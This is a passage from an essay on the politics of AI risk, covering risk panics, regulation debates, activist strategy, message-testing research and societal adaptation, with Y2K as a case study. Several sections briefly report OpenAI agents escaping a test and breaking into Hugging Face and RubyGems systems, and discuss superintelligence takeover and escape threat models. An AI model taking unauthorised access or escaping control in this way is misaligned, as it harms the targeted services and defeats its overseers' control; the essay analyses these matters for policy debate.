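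The local newspaper reported the seepage and then ran many more stories. Lois Gibbs, whose young son had developed epilepsy after starting at the school, read them and went door to door with a petition to close it. Neighbours told her about illnesses they now connected with the dump. On 2 August 1978 the state health commissioner advised pregnant women and children under two to move away. He meant this as a limited precaution, but other residents reasoned that anything that could harm a baby could harm them too. Five days later President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency, and the state agreed to buy the homes of more than 200 families nearest the canal.

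Families a street or two further away now had official confirmation that they lived near a danger, and nobody would buy their houses. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a small study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether 11 was unusual. Two days later, furious residents held two EPA officials in a house for several hours. Carter declared a second emergency that week, which allowed about 700 more families to leave. By December, when Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites across the country, a politician who asked to wait for better data would have seemed indifferent to poisoned children.

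Kuran and Sunstein think this fear grew far beyond the evidence. A later federal study with a comparison group found no excess chromosome damage, and state researchers found no clear overall rise in cancer. Superfund also became very expensive for the number of cancers it prevented. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi (1999) estimated that avoiding each cancer case would cost more than $100 million at most of the sites they studied.

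#### What the experts left out

The psychologist Paul Slovic offers a different explanation of why the public and experts disagree. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Yet when Slovic's team asked ordinary people how many deaths nuclear power causes in an average year, they gave low figures.

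The public also considered other things, such as whether an accident could be catastrophic, whether people had chosen the risk, whether it threatened future generations and how well scientists understood it. The experts' rankings mostly followed yearly deaths. Slovic thinks the public's concerns are legitimate and that experts' risk assessments typically omit them. He doesn't claim that the public is always right, and neither ranking can determine how much a society should pay to avoid a dreaded but unlikely accident.

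Evidence from Superfund sites gives Slovic some support. Assessments like Hamilton and Viscusi's counted cancers, while many Love Canal residents had complained about miscarriages and birth defects. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011) compared births within two kilometres of Superfund sites with births slightly further away, before and after the clean-ups. Living close to a site before the clean-up was associated with a 20–25% higher risk of birth defects. Researchers also found more premature births than expected among former Love Canal residents. The frightened parents had poor evidence in 1978, and the EPA's chromosome study made that evidence worse, but they may have been right to suspect harm to pregnancies and babies.

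### Has panic led lawmakers past existing laws?

Critics made a similar charge about AI in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, written for the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the result "mass panic", which they consider the worst setting for making policy, and asked why legislators didn't just use existing laws. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for a free-market foundation, Chisholm (2026) made much the same complaint about legislators in Washington and dozens of state capitals.

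About as many voters had feared losing control of AI a year earlier, so the polls don't show a mass panic, at least not in what people believe. Coxon's warning seems to have drawn politicians' and journalists' attention to that existing fear.

Some of that attention did resemble a cascade. Wimbish and Dayen describe how Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Because the two come from the same company and have heard the same arguments, their views should count for less than those of two independent witnesses. But news also came out in those weeks that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. That was a separate event, and it is evidence about how the systems behave. Worrying about a 10% chance of extinction is also not probability neglect. A sceptic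 would have to show that the estimate is wrong, and neither side can prove its number because nobody can calculate it from past cases.

#### The laws already on the books

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has made the most detailed case for using existing law. In *Slippery slop*, she lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law, and says enforcers should immediately hold AI executives accountable for their systems' hacking. She also warned against letting discussions of new legal regimes distract from laws already in force, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*.

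So far there is little sign that fear has had this effect. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. The same Common Dreams article reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium" because China might catch up. Meanwhile, officials made more use of existing law. The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and eight states sued OpenAI in October. Khan doubts that the FTC will pursue the matter seriously, but in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she blames the administration's closeness to wealthy executives rather than panic.

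Existing law also has gaps that alarm didn't create. Courts mostly award damages after somebody has been hurt, which is no use against a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or cost more than a company could pay. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, which a prosecutor may struggle to prove when an AI agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. Khan's argument is about what to do first, and she too says that Congress will need to legislate. She suggests compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

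#### Whom frightened people trust

Fear might distort AI policy more by changing whom people trust. In a health scare, anxious people turn to doctors, who usually gain little from frightening them, but many of the leading experts on frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Amodei has proposed that the companies coordinate to slow down, which would also suit the market leaders. Khan says this would require an exemption from antitrust law, and compares the idea with Meta's attempts to govern itself from around 2018, when the company was concealing evidence that its products harmed children. Three in four Americans say AI companies aren't doing enough, which suggests that most are wary of such promises.

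Politicians can exploit fear too. Albertson and Gadarian cite a mathematical model by Arthur Lupia and Jesse Menning (2009), in which leaders can raise false alarms most easily when citizens never find out whether the threat was real. Distant, abstract dangers such as human extinction from AI fit that description. The hacking incidents do not, because victims and outside investigators can check what happened. A lack of feedback would also help a politician give false reassurance, so the model is not a reason to trust calmer politicians more.

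In a study published in 2025, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether alarming forecasts about AI change what people want from government. They divided more than 2,000 American participants into groups, told some that human-level AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a comparison group no forecast. The nearer dates did little to change support for policies such as retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. Zhang had found much the same in an earlier experiment on automation. Both experiments were about jobs and took place before the incidents of 2026, so they don't show how fear of losing control affects support for audits or a pause. To find out, researchers could ask some people to list their worries about AI and others to list any thoughts about it, as Albertson and Gadarian did with immigration, then measure both groups' support for these policies right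 away and again a few months later.

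## Do mass campaigns help or harm the case for caution?

People who fear losing control of AI have argued for years about how much to involve the public. Most of them used to take jobs in AI companies, government or think tanks, where they could press for caution in private. Others organise marches and petitions. Both groups want to reduce the same danger, so they disagree mainly about how politics works.

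### Elmore's case for going public

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, argued for public campaigns in 2023. She began with movements that changed the law, such as those against slavery and for women's votes. She conceded that it is hard to prove what caused such changes, but thought even a small chance of success justified the effort when so much was at stake. Large majorities already told pollsters that they wanted AI to develop slowly, so campaigners mostly had to turn that opinion into pressure.

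She then argued that hardly anybody was doing this. Protests need different skills from technical research and cost little, so they wouldn't take staff or much money away from other work. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, estimated in *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* that civic groups working on AI safety received less than 0.1% of global AI funding. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an online essay, complains that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried activism or coalition-building.

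Elmore also expected outside pressure to help the insiders. Independent evaluators need AI companies' permission to test their models, and a company that fears angry voters has more reason to grant it. She took this idea from animal welfare, where meat producers negotiate with moderate groups partly because radical ones might break into their farms and film the animals. She preferred the demand "pause" to "regulate" because "pause" is hard to misunderstand and makes milder rules look reasonable.

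Her examples are nearly all successes, and she didn't count the movements that failed. One of them, the temperance campaign, got alcohol banned across the United States in 1920, but the country repealed the ban 13 years later. Success can also be slow. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that Britain's abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later. That is too long for campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

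Local campaigns have been quicker. San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019, and campaigners won the ban without a national movement. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), says activists won bans in cities like San Francisco by rallying around Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police arrested because of a false match, but his arrest came in January 2020, after San Francisco's ban had passed.

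### Leicht's case against building a movement

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a mass movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. Most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about loss of control, he says, so a large movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and technology companies. It would also need a simple, fixed demand, while the most useful AI policy keeps changing. If campaigners had united in 2023 behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, he argues, their demand would now be unworkable.

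Road-safety campaigners can watch the number of deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the figures justify it. An AI movement can't adjust its demands this way, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects it to cling to old demands or drift towards whatever angers its members most. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little about the original danger.

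Leicht also thinks a movement could spoil support that already exists. In his view, the Senate refused to block state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition to the plan was genuine. If wealthy funders had visibly organised that opposition, the plan's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. Officials might then also distrust experts who share the movement's funders. He would rather support narrow groups, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people campaigning against abusive images. In reply to a critic, he said he had no objection to people engaging with the issue, only to others strategically building up that engagement.

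Elmore had already answered some of this, writing that campaigners supply the general aim and legislators work out the details. But she underrates how easily the details can go wrong. The data-centre votes of November 2026 are a good example of what Leicht fears, because limiting a building's electricity use does very little to control an AI system, though no AI safety movement started those local campaigns. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives a better reply in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He says Congress will deal with AI one way or another and whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result, so staying away doesn't keep the debate in expert hands.

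As predicted, critics have accused Irreplaceable of astroturfing, and OpenAI has suggested that its competitors may be funding advocacy groups. There is little sign so far that these accusations have led politicians to ignore public opinion. Trump signed his accord with AI companies a month after Irreplaceable's launch, though that summer's hacking incidents are much more likely to have prompted it than the group was.

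#### Could the issue become partisan?

Elmore worried most that one party would adopt the cause. She imagined Trump calling for a pause and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a veteran of campaigns on climate and inequality, describes a split between left and right as almost inevitable.

Polarisation over AI was still limited in early 2026. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a February poll of 1,976 American adults, 62% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were very concerned about AI spreading misinformation or manipulating opinion. The gap between the parties was wider in the September poll on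 the speed of development. This suggests that a campaign to slow AI faces more partisan resistance than a campaign against particular harms. It doesn't show that the parties are moving apart, because the questions differ.

Elmore thinks that AI will become political whether or not anyone campaigns, and that a broad coalition is the best protection. That seems right, since senators and presidents get far more attention than PauseAI. But no study has separated the effect of campaigners from that of politicians.

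### Do extreme activists hurt moderate ones?

Elmore and Leicht disagree most directly about the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's most extreme members affect support for its moderates. Extremists may make moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The first group had either a moderate or a radical goal and used either peaceful or extreme tactics, such as dousing delivery trucks with blood and advocating violence against farmers. The second group was always the same moderate one. The other experiment, with 1,656 people, repeated this design with climate groups.

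People liked a group much less when it used extreme tactics, but their support for a moderate group with the same cause rose slightly. Average support for the moderate animal rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. For the moderate climate group, it rose from 69 to 73 out of 100, and people's stated willingness to act on the group's behalf rose from 49 to 53. Both increases in support were about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly half the average effect of a frightening health message. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, and support for the wider cause didn't fall.

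Radical goals had no such effect on support for the moderates. This matters for AI because PauseAI has a radical goal but doesn't allow its members to break the law. On this evidence, demanding a pause neither helps nor harms the groups that want audits, which undermines part of both Elmore's and Leicht's arguments. But the experiments measured support for organisations and didn't test whether a radical demand makes milder laws seem more acceptable.

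Other studies support a small benefit for moderates, but not consistently. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. Reading about extreme activists raised support for the moderates in a British dispute over university catering (485 participants). In an experiment on American protests against fracking (455 participants), it only lowered support for the extremists. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But a United Nations climate summit opened the same week and could have affected both awareness and support.

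Extreme protests may hurt a cause even if they help its moderates. In six earlier experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, such protests made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Leicht knows about this research and replies that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues also expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convince people that the two groups are one. Their participants read about two separate organisations a few minutes apart, which makes the contrast easy to see. In AI the groups are linked, since Irreplaceable shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety.

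On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack at once. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too fast was almost the same in September as in February. By this rough test, the attack doesn't seem to have reduced public support for the cause much, but polls don't measure whether officials became less willing to listen to experts linked with campaigners.

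### Which warnings move people?

Campaigners also disagree about whether to talk about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first on average, children second and extinction last. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests their exact wording mattered less.

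This method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every message persuades people. With only three messages per theme, a single odd one can also distort the result, as when a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score for mental health. Participants didn't have to sign or attend anything. In focus groups, people worried a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message may therefore not produce the most campaigners.

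Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that try to influence AI policy or run campaigns, say extinction ranked low partly because people are reluctant to think about death. Their test can't show that this was the reason. But the nuclear freeze campaign drew enormous crowds with warnings of annihilation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people in the 1980s remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

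Social Change Lab got a similar result in Britain in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to the online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. But in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding request on Manifund for message experiments, the group acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment may not bring anyone into a campaign.

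All of this research came before OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test. The disclosure gave campaigners a concrete example of loss of control, which the earlier messages lacked. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August, in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The story that worked with both began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face and then to future catastrophes, and ended with what government could do. Focus groups are too small to settle the matter, but these suggest that campaigners can talk about catastrophe if they don't start with it.

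### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The AI Now Institute and some other critics object that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in a comparison group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

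The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

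This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. But people rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Critics mostly have in mind legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money, and no experiment has tested these groups. The laws passed so far don't show much crowding out. Illinois banned AI therapy and the EU banned AI-generated abuse images in the same period that California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk.

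The two camps can also work together. Half of the people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026 came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on existing harms, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

### When the predicted harm doesn't arrive

People who issue a warning can lose credibility if nothing happens by the expected date. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether residents of the Carolinas evacuated for the next hurricane. Those residents got an official forecast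 for each storm and could see that the danger was real, whereas people who hear warnings about extinction from AI have no earlier cases to go by.

AI has had at least one false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have mocked the decision ever since, but public concern about AI has grown greatly, so the false alarm did no lasting damage.

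Warnings that give a date for extinction, such as Jacob Coxon's for the end of the decade, are riskier. If no disaster occurred by 2030, the damage to such a warning's credibility would depend on how confident it was. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be right or to be worrying about nothing. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of disaster by 2030 and none occurs, the listener's trust should fall only from 50% to 47%. If the forecaster said 90%, it should fall to 9%.

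Few listeners do this calculation, and many will remember "could" as "will". Campaigners can protect themselves by stating probabilities and by predicting smaller events that people can check sooner, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test. The incidents of 2026 helped those who had warned of such breakouts, but did not confirm any date for extinction.

### Arguing for effect

Campaigners who choose their message by testing it can end up saying whatever works, rather than what they think is most important or even true. Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy, who both want to prevent superintelligence, criticised this habit on their own side in 2023, accusing colleagues of hiding how worried they were in order to seem reasonable. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, adds that hiding these worries solves the wrong problem, because most politicians and voters have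 never heard the argument about extinction. He says campaigners should simply explain it.

Campaigners can also make the opposite mistake and exaggerate. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman later said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He also told Transformer that his main concern was extinction, but that campaigners had to take "side roads" through issues like children and data centres.

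Campaigning on a side issue is honest if the campaigner believes what she says about it and supports a policy that would help. AI may well harm children, and somebody who fears extinction can sincerely want to prevent that too. It becomes dishonest when she repeats a claim she doubts because it attracts supporters. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that he and broader anti-AI groups disagree even about how much data centres' water use matters. A safety group that kept quiet about such a disagreement would gain allies but lose some of the expert credibility that both Elmore's insiders and Leicht depend on.

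Lost trust is also hard to win back. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt, and that a failed attempt teaches them enough to resist the next one. The essay offers this as a rule of thumb, not a finding, but if it holds, a campaign that loses people's trust by exaggerating in its first message would find it harder to persuade them later.

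Leicht's narrow groups must be independent to avoid the charge of fakery he makes against a mass movement. The charge would not apply to a youth group that opposes abusive images because its members care about the issue. But Leicht also values such groups because they give AI safety policy "cloud cover and political muscle", and if safety funders chose them for that purpose, they would be open to the same charge.

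## Is the effort better spent on preparation?

Mass movements and narrow interest groups both succeed only if a government or a company decides to act differently, but a hospital can secure its own network without persuading OpenAI of anything. Some researchers therefore want people who worry about AI to put more effort into helping society withstand it. They can hold this view without being determinists, as long as they believe that a dangerous capability, once one company has it, will sooner or later reach people who misuse it.

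### The case for adapting

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider consequences. Rules for AI developers act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by making dangerous use harder or costlier, defending against it, or limiting the damage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can hide employees' contact details, train staff to recognise such emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't rely on what he steals.

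Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important because AI keeps getting cheaper to copy. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators who wanted to control AI systems of a given ability would have to supervise more developers, including smaller ones and perhaps one day individuals.

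Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, bases a strategy on this fall in cost in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that a government can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep terrorists from getting a model that could help a novice make smallpox, it has to restrict that level of ability for ever. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

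Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its general spread. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities and by forecasting them earlier, so her strategy also involves steering the pace to some extent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more hostile to restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud. The main defences therefore have to be where attacks arrive, in tools such as spam filters and web browsers. Restricting powerful models would also take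 them away from defenders, who can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do. And if only a few companies could build such models, a flaw in one of them would expose everyone who relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that because experts will go on disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is, governments should prefer policies that help no matter who turns out to be right. Their examples include early-warning systems, technical staff for government and whistleblower protections. But they also recommend open models and competition between developers, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control, so these measures aren't neutral and people who fear that outcome can't be expected to accept them.

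Most of these writers don't see preparation as a replacement for steering. Bernardi and colleagues call it a complement, and their senior author, Markus Anderljung, has argued elsewhere for limits on access. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect such limits to become more necessary as AI becomes more capable.

### What people have done so far

Preparation has gone furthest in cyber defence. Google has added language models to tools that search open-source software for flaws. *Monday AI Radar #21* describes how Anthropic gave key companies a head start with its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has funded security work through grants. Other systems learn a network's normal activity and respond to deviations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) compares this to an immune system.

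In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies still lack the capacity to defend themselves. They find encouragement in the response to the internet's early worms, programs that spread by themselves and did billions of dollars of damage. Developers began repairing flaws faster, testing software automatically and paying people to report bugs, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites, and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

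The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures how long Toner's buffer lasts for hacking by comparing closed models with those that anyone can download and run. Through most of 2025, the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed ones released 6 to 10 months earlier. By July 2026, the gap had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. That is long enough to repair software and train staff, but not to replace the old control systems in a power station.

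The institute and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Moonshot has since released the model for anyone to download, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do against a well-run bank. It is more worrying for the schools and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

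Preparation in biosecurity relies on the fact that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. The American government announced screening rules for federally funded buyers of DNA in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening as something to be done.

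For workers, preparation means retraining, insurance against lost wages and a stronger safety net, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would also make the public less anxious about AI. There is some evidence that preparation can help. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme that retrained people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some applicants happened to get lenient officials and others strict ones, so he could compare similar people who did and didn't get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end they were no longer earning more each year. Congress let the programme stop taking new applicants in 2022.

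Preparing for incidents involves reporting them, practising the response and keeping spare systems, such as backup power for hospitals. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York therefore count as preparation, even though people who wanted to restrain dangerous models campaigned for those laws.

### Two ways to reduce the same harm

Expected harm is the chance of a bad event multiplied by the loss if it happens, or p × L. Suppose the event is criminals getting hold of a model that can attack power grids, and L is the average loss that follows, counting failed attacks as no loss. If p = 0.10 and L = 100, the expected harm is 10. Steering that cuts p by a tenth, to 0.09, lowers the expected harm to 9, and so does preparation that cuts L by a tenth, to 90. Doing both lowers it to 0.09 × 90 = 8.1, a reduction of 1.9.

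The reduction in expected harm is slightly less than 2 because preparation does no good in the cases that steering has already prevented. So the multiplication is not in itself a reason to do both. If the same effort could cut p by a fifth and leave L alone, expected harm would fall to 8, slightly less than 8.1. The better reason to divide the effort is that the first measures of each kind are usually the easiest. Teaching a hospital's staff not to reuse passwords takes much less effort than rebuilding its network.

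People who favour steering and people who favour preparation therefore disagree mainly about which factor effort can change. Steering is useless if nothing can change p, and preparation is useless if nothing can reduce L.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like this one because there are no past AI disasters to calculate from and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10. It matters less for comparing the two approaches, since cutting either factor by a tenth removes a tenth of the expected harm whatever the numbers are. But nobody has good evidence about how much effort either cut would take.

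The same effort can change both p and L. If open models helped defenders enough to cut L from 100 to 90, but raised p from 0.10 to 0.12, expected harm would rise from 10 to 10.8. Delay can also affect L. A law that postponed a capability by a year would reduce L if hospitals used the year to secure their networks, even if the capability then spread just as widely. Campaigners for a slowdown would then be helping people who prefer preparation.

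### Harm that nobody can repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, reject preparation for superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, using methods that humans, being less intelligent, could not foresee and so could not defend against. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. In their view, L is fixed at the worst possible value and only p matters, so they want an international ban.

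Toner accepts part of this. She says her argument covers misuse by people, not takeover by AI, and that she is much less confident adaptation would help with machines smarter than their makers. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that smaller shocks could do permanent damage. Mass unemployment, for example, could make a society so unstable that helping the unemployed would become much harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They argue that no organisation would trust an AI system with important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that misread its instructions disastrously would fail those earlier tests. But extending trust gradually doesn't protect against a system that takes access it hasn't been given, as OpenAI's agents did in July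 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The same incident supports another of their arguments, that ordinary defences work against both criminals and uncontrolled AI. Secure networks make it harder for a system to escape, copy itself or acquire computing power, so they can reduce p even if L is fixed. This helps against systems like those of 2026, which look for the same weaknesses as human hackers. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence would find others. If they are right, no amount of security would stop a superintelligence, but security could still keep weaker systems from doing serious damage before one is built.

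### Can preparation do without worry?

If preparation is useful whatever happens with AI, governments shouldn't need pressure from frightened voters to fund it. Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk published by the World Bank, that there was work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track". In May 2026 he and Kapoor called American resilience policy underwhelming and blamed the federal government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict AI companies, which bear most of the cost.

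Preparation also costs money before anyone can see a benefit. Bernardi and colleagues note that preparation requires shared awareness of the danger, and that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. Worry can create that awareness sooner. The best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem.

#### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1999 became 99. Many programs would therefore read 2000 as 1900. People feared that payrolls, banks, air traffic control, and the chips inside lifts and power stations would all fail on 1 January 2000.

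Y2K repairs were hard to fund at first. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) described their cost as "difficult to justify to taxpayers or shareholders". Attitudes had begun to change in 1998, when President Clinton appointed a council to coordinate the work and newspapers in several countries began covering the problem. The United States eventually spent about $100 billion. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion.

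Very little went wrong. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists late payments from Medicare, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency phone lines in several places and a fault in a spy satellite system. The committee concluded that the spending had been justified. But the most frightening forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2,000. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, and tests late that year put the rate at 0.001%.

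When little goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether precautions were necessary, but in this case some countries had taken few. In September 1999 the committee named China, Russia and Italy among the likely trouble spots, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official body on the problem first met only that February, and its head estimated that 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks. The Australian economist Quiggin (2004) adds in *The Y2K scare* that eastern European governments almost entirely ignored the problem. None of these countries had serious failures.

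The Senate committee offered several explanations. It had known little about how much other countries depended on computers. Many had made repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that started earlier, or had turned their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign branches, and utilities had put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. The committee's chairman thought that some countries were too embarrassed to report failures (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

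Quiggin finds most of this unconvincing. Italy was full of computers, and countries with older software should have had more trouble, not less. He also asks why Australia didn't wait if latecomers could copy other countries' work so cheaply. Presumably somebody had to go first, but not every rich country had to.

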